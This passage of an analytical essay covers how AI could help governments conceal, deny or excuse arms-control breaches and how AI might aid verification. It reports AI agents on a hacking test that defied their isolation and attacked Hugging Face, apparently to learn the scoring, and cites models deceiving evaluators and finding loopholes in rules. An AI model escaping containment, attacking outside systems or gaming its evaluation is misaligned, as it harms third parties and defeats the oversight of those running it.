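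Chinese officials have identified the same problem. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments among its risks. It also recommends that developers validate safety during training. Zhao points out that the framework is only guidance and gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right of access.

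China's binding rules on generative AI regulate how companies handle and label training data, and they let regulators inspect that data and the algorithms. Some services also need a security assessment before launch. The state can therefore inspect companies directly, whereas Illinois will rely on private auditors. But inspecting the training data would not reveal whether the finished model behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use, and the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development.

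The duties also depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. California at least requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Zhao adds that it may also be unclear whether a company provides a service if it only publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that let others run and modify it.

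## AI and the concealment of nuclear, chemical and biological violations

AI could also help a government break agreements that do not limit AI. The International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US State Department, completed a study of AI and arms control in October 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board expected AI to improve the early detection of nuclear weapons programmes but warned that it was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development".

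These weapons leave different traces, which helps explain the board's split verdict. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state usually needs a large plant to make either. A chemical weapons plant can look like an ordinary chemical factory, and a biological weapons laboratory can look like a medical one. AI can help inspectors search for large plants, but it helps them much less when a violator doesn't need to build one.

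### How AI could hide a breach

A secret weapons programme usually needs specialists, equipment and tests. Specialists may talk, purchases leave trade records, and sensors can pick up some tests from far away. If AI replaces some of the specialists, or simulations replace some of the tests, monitors have less to find. Suppose recruitment, purchases and tests each give monitors an independent 20% chance of noticing a programme. Monitors will then notice it 49% of the time. If AI halves each chance, the figure falls to 27%.

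Scholars disagree about how many specialists AI could replace. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that language models may supply practical know-how that once took years of experience to acquire. But Montgomery, whom they cite, expects states to struggle to absorb AI into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most governments will already employ people who know how to use it.

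A language model can give wrong advice even to someone who knows how to use it. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* mentions an analysis of a 2025 experiment in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models. The models often gave them wrong advice. Newer models may do better, and a state's own experts would catch more of the errors than novices did, so we can't tell from the experiment how many experts a state could do without.

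A violator could also leave its traces in place but make them look normal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the second of two US National Defense University essays on AI and biological weapons, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that a program that can predict what a monitoring system will notice can also predict what it will miss. A violator might use such predictions to make a deliberate outbreak look natural. It would need to know the monitoring system well, which is easier when the parties have negotiated what inspectors may measure. National intelligence agencies are harder to deceive this way because they keep their methods secret.

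The third possibility is to corrupt the data that analysts and their software receive. DiEuliis and her colleagues worry that a government could use AI to generate false public-health data that hide where an outbreak began. It could also raise false alarms to waste investigators' time. Analysts are most vulnerable when the data come from the country they are monitoring, as hospital reports do, and have more control over images from their own satellites. Fabricated images meant for the public are a separate problem because they affect whether people believe a finding, not whether analysts make one.

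The essay identifies weaknesses but reports no experiment and no case in which a state has exploited them. It sensibly recommends that governments let experts try to fool monitoring software before relying on it, and that they compare health data with other evidence, such as supply-chain records and intercepted communications. A violator would then have to keep several sets of false data consistent.

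### A model of hiding and finding nuclear programmes

Allison and Herzog, the second of whom works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, built a mathematical model of the competition between hiding and detection. It centres on a Relative Advantage Index,

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

Here *P* is a score for the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, *D* is a score for the technologies that help others detect it, and *t* is time in years. When the index is positive, the state hiding its program has the advantage.

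In the model, *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50 in 2025, because experts generally think detection has the lead. *P* then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, since even perfect advice can't remove the need for nuclear material. *D* rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7, because governments have historically improved monitoring mostly after a crisis. For instance, the IAEA gained broader inspection powers after the discovery in 1991 of a large Iraqi programme that its safeguards had largely missed.

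The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the index:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(0.4 × *RAI*)).

This chance is about 89% when detection leads by 5 points, 55% when the scores are equal, and 21% when hiding leads by 5. It never falls below 10%, because a leak or a lucky find is always possible. The model also assumes that states begin secret programmes at a rate of one every twenty years.

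The chance of detection drops so steeply that the result depends mainly on how long hiding stays ahead of detection. Each year that hiding is ahead adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. In the slowest scenario, hiding overtakes detection after 6.3 years and stays ahead for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade, adding about 0.17 undetected attempts.

The table compares ordinary monitoring upgrades with a "moonshot" at three rates of progress in concealment. The moonshot adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection more sensitive to the index. The crossover years come from putting the paper's figures into its equations.

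| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Hiding overtakes, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years | Hiding overtakes, moonshot | Undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | Year 10.3 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | Year 7.2 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | Year 1.4 | 0.39 |

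An average of 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33% chance of at least one in the decade.

States might also attempt violations more often if they expected to escape detection. Some now hedge, keeping a civil nuclear industry that could support a weapons programme later. Better concealment might persuade them to start building weapons in secret. In a second version of the model, the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection. With ordinary upgrades, the Transformative AI scenario then has an average of 1.44 undetected attempts and a 76% chance of at least one. The moonshot lowers the average only to 0.90.

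Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest in detection early. When hiding improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. If AI progresses as fast as in the Transformative scenario, they think governments would gain more by restricting access to the technology or giving states less reason to want a bomb.

The moonshot looks so successful in the Limited AI scenario partly because the calculation stops after ten years. The paper treats detection's lead as permanent, but under its own equations hiding overtakes detection about four months after the decade ends. The investment would therefore gain about four years, unless governments kept upgrading.

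Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast, and most of its inputs are judgments. Nobody has measured either score. The growth rates are based on trends such as the pace of improvement in computer chips and AI models, which do not measure how much AI helps a state hide a weapons programme. The ceiling, the 10% minimum and the fourfold rise in attempts are also their estimates.

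They assume that each of ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a programme in any year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year in total. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives a similar rate of about 0.06 a year. But this count can't include programmes that nobody found, which are the ones the model is about.

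The steepness of the detection curve is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog chose it to match the IAEA's target of a roughly 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, which is not a measured success rate. Because detection starts 30 points ahead, the formula actually puts today's chance of catching a secret programme above 99.99%, which is far too high given what the IAEA missed in Iraq.

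The paper also says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but the formula gives a reduction of only about 6%. The model's most useful result, which does not depend on these details, is that a violator may have several years to act if hiding improves steadily while monitors upgrade only after a crisis.

### How AI can help monitors

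AI could also speed up detection, especially where analysts have more images and records than they can examine. Outside researchers can already find large military projects without access to the country. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that they discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. A program that compares new satellite pictures with old ones could direct analysts to such projects sooner.

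Satellites might replace some of the inspections that ended with New START. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the United States and Russia keep the treaty's limits and check them mainly from space. It calls the method "cooperative technical means" because each side would deliberately make its weapons visible to the other's satellites.

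Under their proposal, a country could open its silo doors when a satellite passed overhead, so the other side could see which held missiles. It could put unique markings on bombers and mobile launchers to help the other side count them. AI would identify and count bombers in ordinary photographs and radar images, the latter of which satellites can take at night and through cloud. The report illustrates this with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software picked out aeroplanes and helicopters.

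Warheads are harder to count because they sit under a missile's nose cone. The parties could agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, much as New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Or they could uncover the re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry the warheads, during a satellite pass. The satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the number of casings would set an upper limit on how many warheads the missile carried at that moment. Because a country might add warheads later, Morić and Korda suggest using radar to watch for unexplained traffic around storage sites.

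Arms control without inspectors has a precedent. Until 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never ratified, and relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. Morić and Korda admit that a satellite-based system would leave some uncertainty, but they expect it to be easier to negotiate than inspections and to make cheating more expensive. That is a reasonable trade while Russia refuses intrusive inspections.

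The proposal is better at counting weapons that a country agrees to show than at finding weapons it has hidden. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, list harder tasks for remote monitoring, including detecting undeclared uranium mines and secret sites that produce nuclear material or store weapons. Allison and Herzog report early promise for AI that analyses heat in satellite images, but automatic detection is still difficult when countries disguise their nuclear sites. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that such tools could alter the trade-off between transparency and security.

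The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already uses machine learning to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, the problem that divided Khrushchev and Washington in 1963. It combines seismic readings with sounds in the air and sea and with traces of radioactive material. It aims to detect at least 90% of one-kiloton explosions, but smaller tests would be harder to catch. Intelligence agencies also use software to look for illicit purchases in trade, shipping and financial records.

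Even an accurate detection program can produce too many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a program checks 10,000 industrial sites, five of which hide forbidden work. If it flags 90% of the forbidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 104 alarms, of which only four or five will be real. If inspectors then applied an independent check with the same error rates to the flagged sites, perhaps using trade records, about five alarms would remain, four of them real.

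Requiring both checks to agree creates a weakness, because a violator has to evade only one of them. If violators disguised their purchases well enough to cut the second check's success rate from 90% to 20%, inspectors would find about one of the five sites instead of four. Inspectors could investigate every site that failed either check, but then they would have about 200 false alarms.

Monitoring agencies may also be slow to adopt AI tools. The IAEA is experimenting with machine learning for remote monitoring and inspections, but Allison and Herzog warn that a promising program can go unused for years while officials test its reliability and governments object to what it might reveal. A violator using commercial AI faces fewer such delays.

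### Why the Biological Weapons Convention is most exposed

The IAEA inspects civil nuclear programmes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no equivalent body. Lentzos (2025) noted in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, prepared for a United Nations committee, that the convention still lacked a formal verification mechanism.

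Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came closest to creating an inspection system in the 1990s, when they began negotiating a legally binding protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks ended. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Most governments may have little desire for such weapons, but the convention has no inspectors to detect violations by those that want them.

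Without inspectors, other countries have to rely on intelligence, informants and investigations of suspicious outbreaks. AI could weaken these sources by reducing the number of people who know about a programme or by corrupting health data. DiEuliis and her colleagues also warn that a government could use fabricated evidence to accuse an innocent rival. There is no standing inspectorate that could visit the accused country's laboratories and clear it.

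AI may also make it harder for investigators to establish who caused an outbreak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, says that AI could help attackers evade existing attribution methods but could also improve those methods. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (Atlantic Council, 2026), the commission calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance and for tracing biological agents to their source.

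Better attribution would be especially useful against states. RAND (2026), announcing a report that proposes nine safeguards, argues that limiting access to materials and information may stop a lone attacker but is less likely to stop a well-funded state programme. Raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught may be a better way to discourage a state. RAND therefore calls for systems that combine warning signs that look harmless separately. It cautions that several of its safeguards would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

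### The American proposal for AI verification

President Trump told the United Nations on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to use this unexpected opening instead of dwelling on the details. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov also welcomed the idea, according to Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*.

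Trump gave few details about the system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a long-time observer of the convention's meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. His administration published no plan for the system and submitted no paper on it to the talks in Geneva that December.

US officials instead explained the idea at a lunchtime event on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help countries prepare the declarations they exchange to build confidence. He said it could also flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and help investigators attribute an attack. He mentioned verification measures only as a later possibility, and he did not mention AI in his closing remarks on verification. According to The Trench, the officials sidestepped questions about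 how they would establish that an AI system worked.

Without a new treaty, AI could do some of what DiNanno described. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members compare and interpret information, but could not create a verification regime without their agreement. This seems right, because AI might detect a mismatch between a country's declaration and its scientific publications, but it could not enter a laboratory. If a government kept a secret programme out of both the declaration and the publications, AI might have nothing to compare.

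The American proposal had made little visible progress by August 2026, when the convention's members met again. The only working paper on the opening day came from Iran and dealt with attacks on medical and biological facilities. CBW Events records that the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The White House may also have few people to develop the proposal. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says that a biosecurity team of about 30 under Biden had shrunk to a handful, some part-time or on loan.

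Negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of their draft report, at least informally, by the end of the August session. But they have to approve the whole text by consensus, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of it in recent sessions. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. If members adopt the report, it would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. It would only set up another working group to discuss possible measures on compliance and verification.

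## How AI helps a violator deny or excuse a breach

Even after others notice its breach, a government may escape punishment by calling the evidence fake, blaming a malfunctioning machine, or arguing that the agreement allowed what it did. Governments made such excuses long before AI, but AI can make them more believable or easier to keep up. A violator then faces weaker consequences, even if monitors detect as many breaches as before.

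### How fakes weaken true evidence

Suppose a satellite company publishes a picture that seems to show a banned missile outside a factory. An undecided government had put the chance of a breach at 10%. It thinks such a picture would appear 60% of the time if there were a breach and 1% of the time if there were not, perhaps because an analyst mistook a fuel tank for a missile. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a breach, given the picture, is

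(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose that convincing forgeries become cheap, and the government raises the 1% to 10%. The same picture gives

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.40.

The picture may be genuine, but the government now thinks such a picture is only six times more likely to appear if there was a breach than if there wasn't, instead of sixty times. If the government votes for sanctions only when it is at least 75% sure of a breach, it would have voted for them when it thought the ratio was sixty, but it won't now that it thinks the ratio is six.

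The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit to a guilty party the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an inference of this kind and measures it by the doubt that remains about a genuine recording, which rises from 13% to 60% in the example.

The liar's dividend grows when people believe that fakes are common, so a violator could increase it by spreading fakes of its own. This might work even if the fakes were exposed. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that exposing a fake can cause as much confusion as the fake itself.

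A violator with a bad reputation gains less from the possibility of forgery. If the undecided government had put the chance of a breach at 50% before it saw the picture, the picture would have raised that to 98% without the forgery problem and to 86% with it. A second piece of evidence also helps the government. If a shipping record is six times as likely to exist if there was a breach than if there wasn't, and nobody could have forged it along with the picture, it raises the earlier 40% to 80%.

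A denial may remind people that evidence can be faked, and it gives governments that would rather not act a reason to wait. It shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether a breach happened, because innocent and guilty governments both deny accusations.

A claim of forgery can therefore be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines how the International Criminal Court should handle such claims, which its judges have yet to rule on. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order might say that somebody cloned his voice. To answer him, investigators may need the original file, the phone that recorded it, the platform's records and an expert witness. As with a drone's engagement record, a hash could show only that nobody had altered the file since investigators collected it.

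Dashti proposes that anyone who calls a piece of evidence fake should have to give a specific reason before the court orders a closer examination. That seems a fair compromise, since examining every video would be slow and expensive, and demanding proof of forgery would be unfair to defendants who cannot afford experts. But most arms-control disputes have no judge to control the timetable, so a violator could keep raising new doubts.

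### Experiments on false claims of fakery

Researchers have tested the liar's dividend mainly on voters. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, while 3,467 people in two of the experiments watched a video.

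The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician claimed that the story was false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The table gives the effect on support for the politician in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' answers varied.

| Incident | Politician's claim | Compared with | Change in support |
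|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Nobody can tell what is true | Silence | +0.17 |
| Written | Opponents are lying | Silence | +0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can tell what is true | Silence | No significant change in either experiment |
| Video | Opponents are lying | Silence | No significant change in one experiment, +0.14 in the other |
| Written | Nobody can tell what is true | An apology | +0.10 |
| Written | Nobody can tell what is true | A plain denial | +0.06, not significant |

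For written stories, a false claim of misinformation meaningfully reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician made the false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

Claiming that evidence is fake looks less effective when compared with a plain denial. If it works no better than saying "I didn't do it", the existence of fakes may have done little to help liars. But Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also have become more effective because people know about fakes. Their experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

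It is also unclear whether the claims changed what people believed. In the last experiment, which had the clearest question about this, belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. In the earlier experiments, the claims mostly produced no such change compared with the politician staying silent. Some participants may have wanted a reason to forgive the politician more than they wanted the truth, and an ally of a government that breaks a treaty could have the same preference.

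Video may have become easier to deny since 2022. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

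This result contradicts the American one less than it first seems to. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the charge, so the apology itself may have lowered the ratings. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The participants, most of them students, also knew little about the politicians and had no other evidence to consult.

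Claiming that evidence is AI-generated does not always convince people. In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said this about a leaked recording of him and two others. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) analysed 105 of the most popular replies to his statement on X and found that 91% distrusted it and 2% believed it. Many commenters thought AI at the time could not have produced the recording, with its inside jokes and overlapping voices. Others cited Ardol's reputation, which in the Bayesian example corresponds to already thinking he was probably guilty.

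Popular comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and AI now produces more convincing speech than it did in 2023. But the case suggests that falsely calling evidence fake can fail badly when the evidence is detailed and the audience knows the accused.

Unlike all these audiences, foreign ministries employ analysts, and some have their own satellites. The dividend should be smallest among governments that can check a picture against their own intelligence and largest among those that have to rely on published evidence, which include many of the countries that vote on sanctions.

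### Fake satellite images in recent wars

Arms-control analysts have more reason to worry about fake satellite images than about fake videos of politicians. Reports of AI-made or AI-edited satellite images followed the four-day war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. Such reports became more common after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026.

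In the best-known example, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures on X that it said showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that the second picture was an altered Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. The same cars were in the same places in both pictures. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool also found a hidden watermark showing that at least part of the image came from Google's AI. By then the post had reached a very large audience.

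The fake was also misleading because Iran had in fact hit American targets. AAP cites reports that two ballistic missiles struck the Al Udeid base in Qatar and notes that genuine satellite images showed damage at the base in Bahrain. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reports that Planet Labs satellite pictures showed real damage to the American system. Anyone who wanted to deny that damage could have pointed to the exposed forgery.

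Forgers will not always leave such obvious clues. A more careful forger would move the cars, and many image generators add no watermark. Detection programs can help, but their results are uncertain. The German broadcaster DW ran another picture from the war through a program that labeled it AI-generated with 73% confidence, and warned readers that such tools raise false alarms.

Analysts can check a suspicious picture more reliably by comparing it with a genuine one of the same place and time, but genuine pictures became scarce during the war. Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. It later restricted the images indefinitely at Washington's request, and customers could no longer routinely get pictures taken after 9 March,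 the Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported. The company said it wanted to keep enemies from using its images to choose targets. The restrictions also made fakes harder to disprove, at a time when the New York Times counted more than 110 AI-made pictures and videos of the war in two weeks.

Technology companies can also make the problem worse by accident. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Google paused an AI feature for satellite images in July 2026 after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected. One critic called the opportunities for abuse "literally boundless". The objectors included the Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers use satellite images to track nuclear weapons.

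All of these cases concerned claims about wars, and none involved a government escaping blame for breaking an arms-control treaty. They do show that people can quickly make passable fake satellite images, and that millions may see them before anyone corrects the record. That raises the second figure in the Bayesian example, though nobody knows by how much.

### Denial before generative AI

Violators have long cast doubt on evidence without AI. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind civilian medical research. When accidents at its facilities caused deadly outbreaks, it invented other explanations and gave international inspectors staged tours, as Kerr recounts in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*.

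Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but used sarin in April 2017, killing dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. President Bashar al-Assad called the attack a fabrication. That year he also dismissed an Amnesty International report on a Syrian prison, saying, "You can forge anything these days… We are living in a fake news era." Schiff and colleagues modeled one of their invented replies on this statement.

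In October 2017 investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Assad's government for the sarin attack. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate the next month. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, Russian officials claimed that rescue workers had staged the scene. Russian military intelligence also tried to hack the OPCW that year, which Kerr sees as part of the same effort to undermine attribution. OPCW investigators did not formally blame the Syrian air force for Douma until January 2023.

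Syria's denials did not stop governments that trusted their own evidence from retaliating. The United States bombed a Syrian air base three days after Khan Shaykhun, and joined Britain and France in further strikes a week after Douma. The collective response was much slower, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Russia would probably have protected its ally anyway, so the delay does not prove that the disinformation campaign worked. But the campaign gave Russia an argument to make when it used its veto, and gave other governments a reason to ask for more investigation.

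Producing false witnesses, documents and videos took a large organisation. Kerr notes that only great powers could mount such campaigns during the Cold War, and that digital tools have since made them faster and cheaper. With generative AI, a smaller state could attempt such a campaign without a patron like Russia, although it would still lack Russia's veto at the UN Security Council.

### Blaming the machine

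When evidence is too strong to dismiss, a violator can admit the act but deny responsibility for it. Defendants in computer-crime cases have long claimed that malicious software or an unknown intruder put illegal files on their machines. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an extension of this "Trojan horse defence". A government whose drones had fired without human approval could similarly blame a software fault.

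This excuse is weaker under international law than it sounds. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and other organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state that chooses to use an AI system is also responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen.

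States accused of using force unlawfully have often said they made an honest mistake, which turns the dispute into an argument about intentions. Marques sees a gradual shift towards asking what happened and whether the state should have expected it. As early as 1986, in Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice used the "scale and effects" of an operation to judge whether it was an armed attack. Marques expects AI to speed up this shift, because there may be no way to find a human intention behind what an AI system did.

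If a drone attacked a border patrol without approval, a court would first ask whether the attack would have happened if the army had not deployed the drone, and then whether the link between the deployment and the attack was direct and foreseeable. If tests had shown that the software sometimes skipped the approval step when its radio link was weak, the army should have expected that an unapproved attack could happen. Enemy interference would not necessarily excuse the army either, because ways of deceiving AI systems are well known. Marques thinks that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented form of manipulation might remove that responsibility.

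International law gives a violator some ways to excuse or deny a breach. A state can plead that an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible, although the 2001 articles rule this out if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. The rules on private companies leave a larger gap. A state is generally responsible for a company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, so a government might say that a company's AI agents acted on their own and that it knew nothing about them. Marques writes about cyber operations and the use of force, and a treaty on AI could define a breach differently.

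Even if a court rejected the excuse, other governments might accept it. Iklé's strongest deterrent depended on the injured country treating a breach as proof of hostile intentions, and a believable claim of an accident removes that proof. It also makes the violator look like the kind of state that members of the managerial school would rather help than punish. Even a partly successful excuse can change a government's decision. In the earlier example of a government that blames a malfunctioning AI system, the breach becomes worthwhile once the excuse reduces the penalty by about 22%.

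### What the Hugging Face break-in changes

The excuse that a machine acted on its own became much more plausible in July 2026. On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that on 20 July it found its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents had been working on a test of their hacking abilities.

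METR investigated the incident independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. On this account, no person at OpenAI ordered the attack.

For four days after the attack was disclosed, the public did not know who was responsible. OpenAI then identified its own agents as the attackers. If the agents had belonged to a state's intelligence service, the service could have kept quiet, and investigators might have spent months working out who was behind the attack. If they had traced it to the service, the service could have said that its agents had escaped from a test. The records that could prove or disprove this would have been on the service's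 own computers, and it would have been reluctant to show them to a rival.

The incident makes it easier to believe a government that says its AI agents caused a breach by accident, because it showed that hundreds of agents can attack an outside company without orders. But an accident is now a weaker excuse, because anyone who deploys similar agents has been warned. Under the standard that Marques favours, a government that repeats the mistake should have foreseen it. A treaty could weaken the excuse further by making parties responsible for what their AI systems do, regardless of intent.

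Other governments could also look at who benefits from the accidents. If faults are random and equally likely to help or hurt the state that owns the system, the chance that five in a row help it is 1 in 32. Real faults don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a run of convenient ones should arouse suspicion. A government that has had a genuine accident can also stop the system, give up what it gained and let outsiders examine the logs, which a cheat would be reluctant to do.

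We don't know how much the excuse would reduce public anger. The experiments on the liar's dividend tested claims that evidence was false, not how people judge a leader who accepts the evidence and blames a machine. People might be more forgiving because nobody meant any harm, or less forgiving because the leader deployed a dangerous system. The excuse therefore might or might not reach the 22% threshold in the model.

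### Arguing that the agreement allowed it

A violator can also admit what it did but dispute whether the rule forbids it. Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory stops at 0.9 × 10²⁶, saves the model, waits a week, then uses another 0.9 × 10²⁶ to train it further. Unless the treaty defines where a run begins and ends, the laboratory can plausibly argue that it carried out two legal runs.

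Lawyers found gaps in treaties long before AI. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited new German armoured ships to 10,000 tons. Germany built "pocket battleships" with much heavier guns than other countries' cruisers, and it understated their weight. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences that would have allowed it to test weapons in space. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and publicly rejected that reading in 1987.

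A language model could search much faster than people can for readings of a treaty that permit what a government wants to do. The government could give it the treaty, the negotiating record and every statement the parties had made since. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues placed models in simulated situations governed by real past regulations and rewarded them for reaching a goal. The models were not told to look for loopholes, but they rediscovered about 61% of the ones people had already found in the rules. When the researchers closed a loophole, the models looked for ways around the new wording. The models were fairly small, so a government could probably obtain better ones.

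The experiment shows that models can find ways to satisfy a text while defeating its purpose. It is weaker evidence about treaties, because the simulation determined whether a loophole worked. In a treaty dispute, other governments decide, and they can reject an argument that fits the wording if they think it is dishonest.

A violator could also use models to gain time by drafting legal objections. Suppose it answers an accusation with 40 objections, each of which takes a lawyer two days to research and rebut. Five lawyers at a treaty's secretariat would need 16 working days. That is more than three weeks, and governments had only two weeks left to act in the earlier example of a sixteen-week training run. Lawyers could always delay an opponent this way, but models make it cheap enough for any government to do in any dispute.

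The accuser can use models too. If models cut the work on each objection to half a day, the same five lawyers would finish in four days. A model could also search for times when the accused government took the opposite position, as Nunn did by hand. Lawyers on both sides would have to check the results, since language models sometimes invent precedents.

Looking for loopholes is most useful before anyone signs an agreement, because closing them afterwards is much harder. Negotiators could ask several AI models to find ways around a draft, then close the gaps. When Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the American export limits of 2022, the United States changed its own rules in 2023. But a treaty usually cannot change without the consent of its parties, one of which may be using the loophole.

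Negotiators could avoid some loopholes by writing a broader rule. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin, so a violator can't escape the ban by redesigning a germ, as it might if the treaty only listed germs by name. But a broad rule leaves more to argue about, and a violator can draw out the debate by claiming that its anthrax is for vaccine research. A treaty could combine a precise rule with a broad one by setting a numerical threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and also forbidding parties to arrange their work to avoid it.

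### From persuading people to blocking sanctions

All three defences depend on persuasion, and AI has become very good at it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Schroeder and colleagues expect governments and others to run thousands of AI personas at once, each adapting its message to a particular community and learning from the replies.

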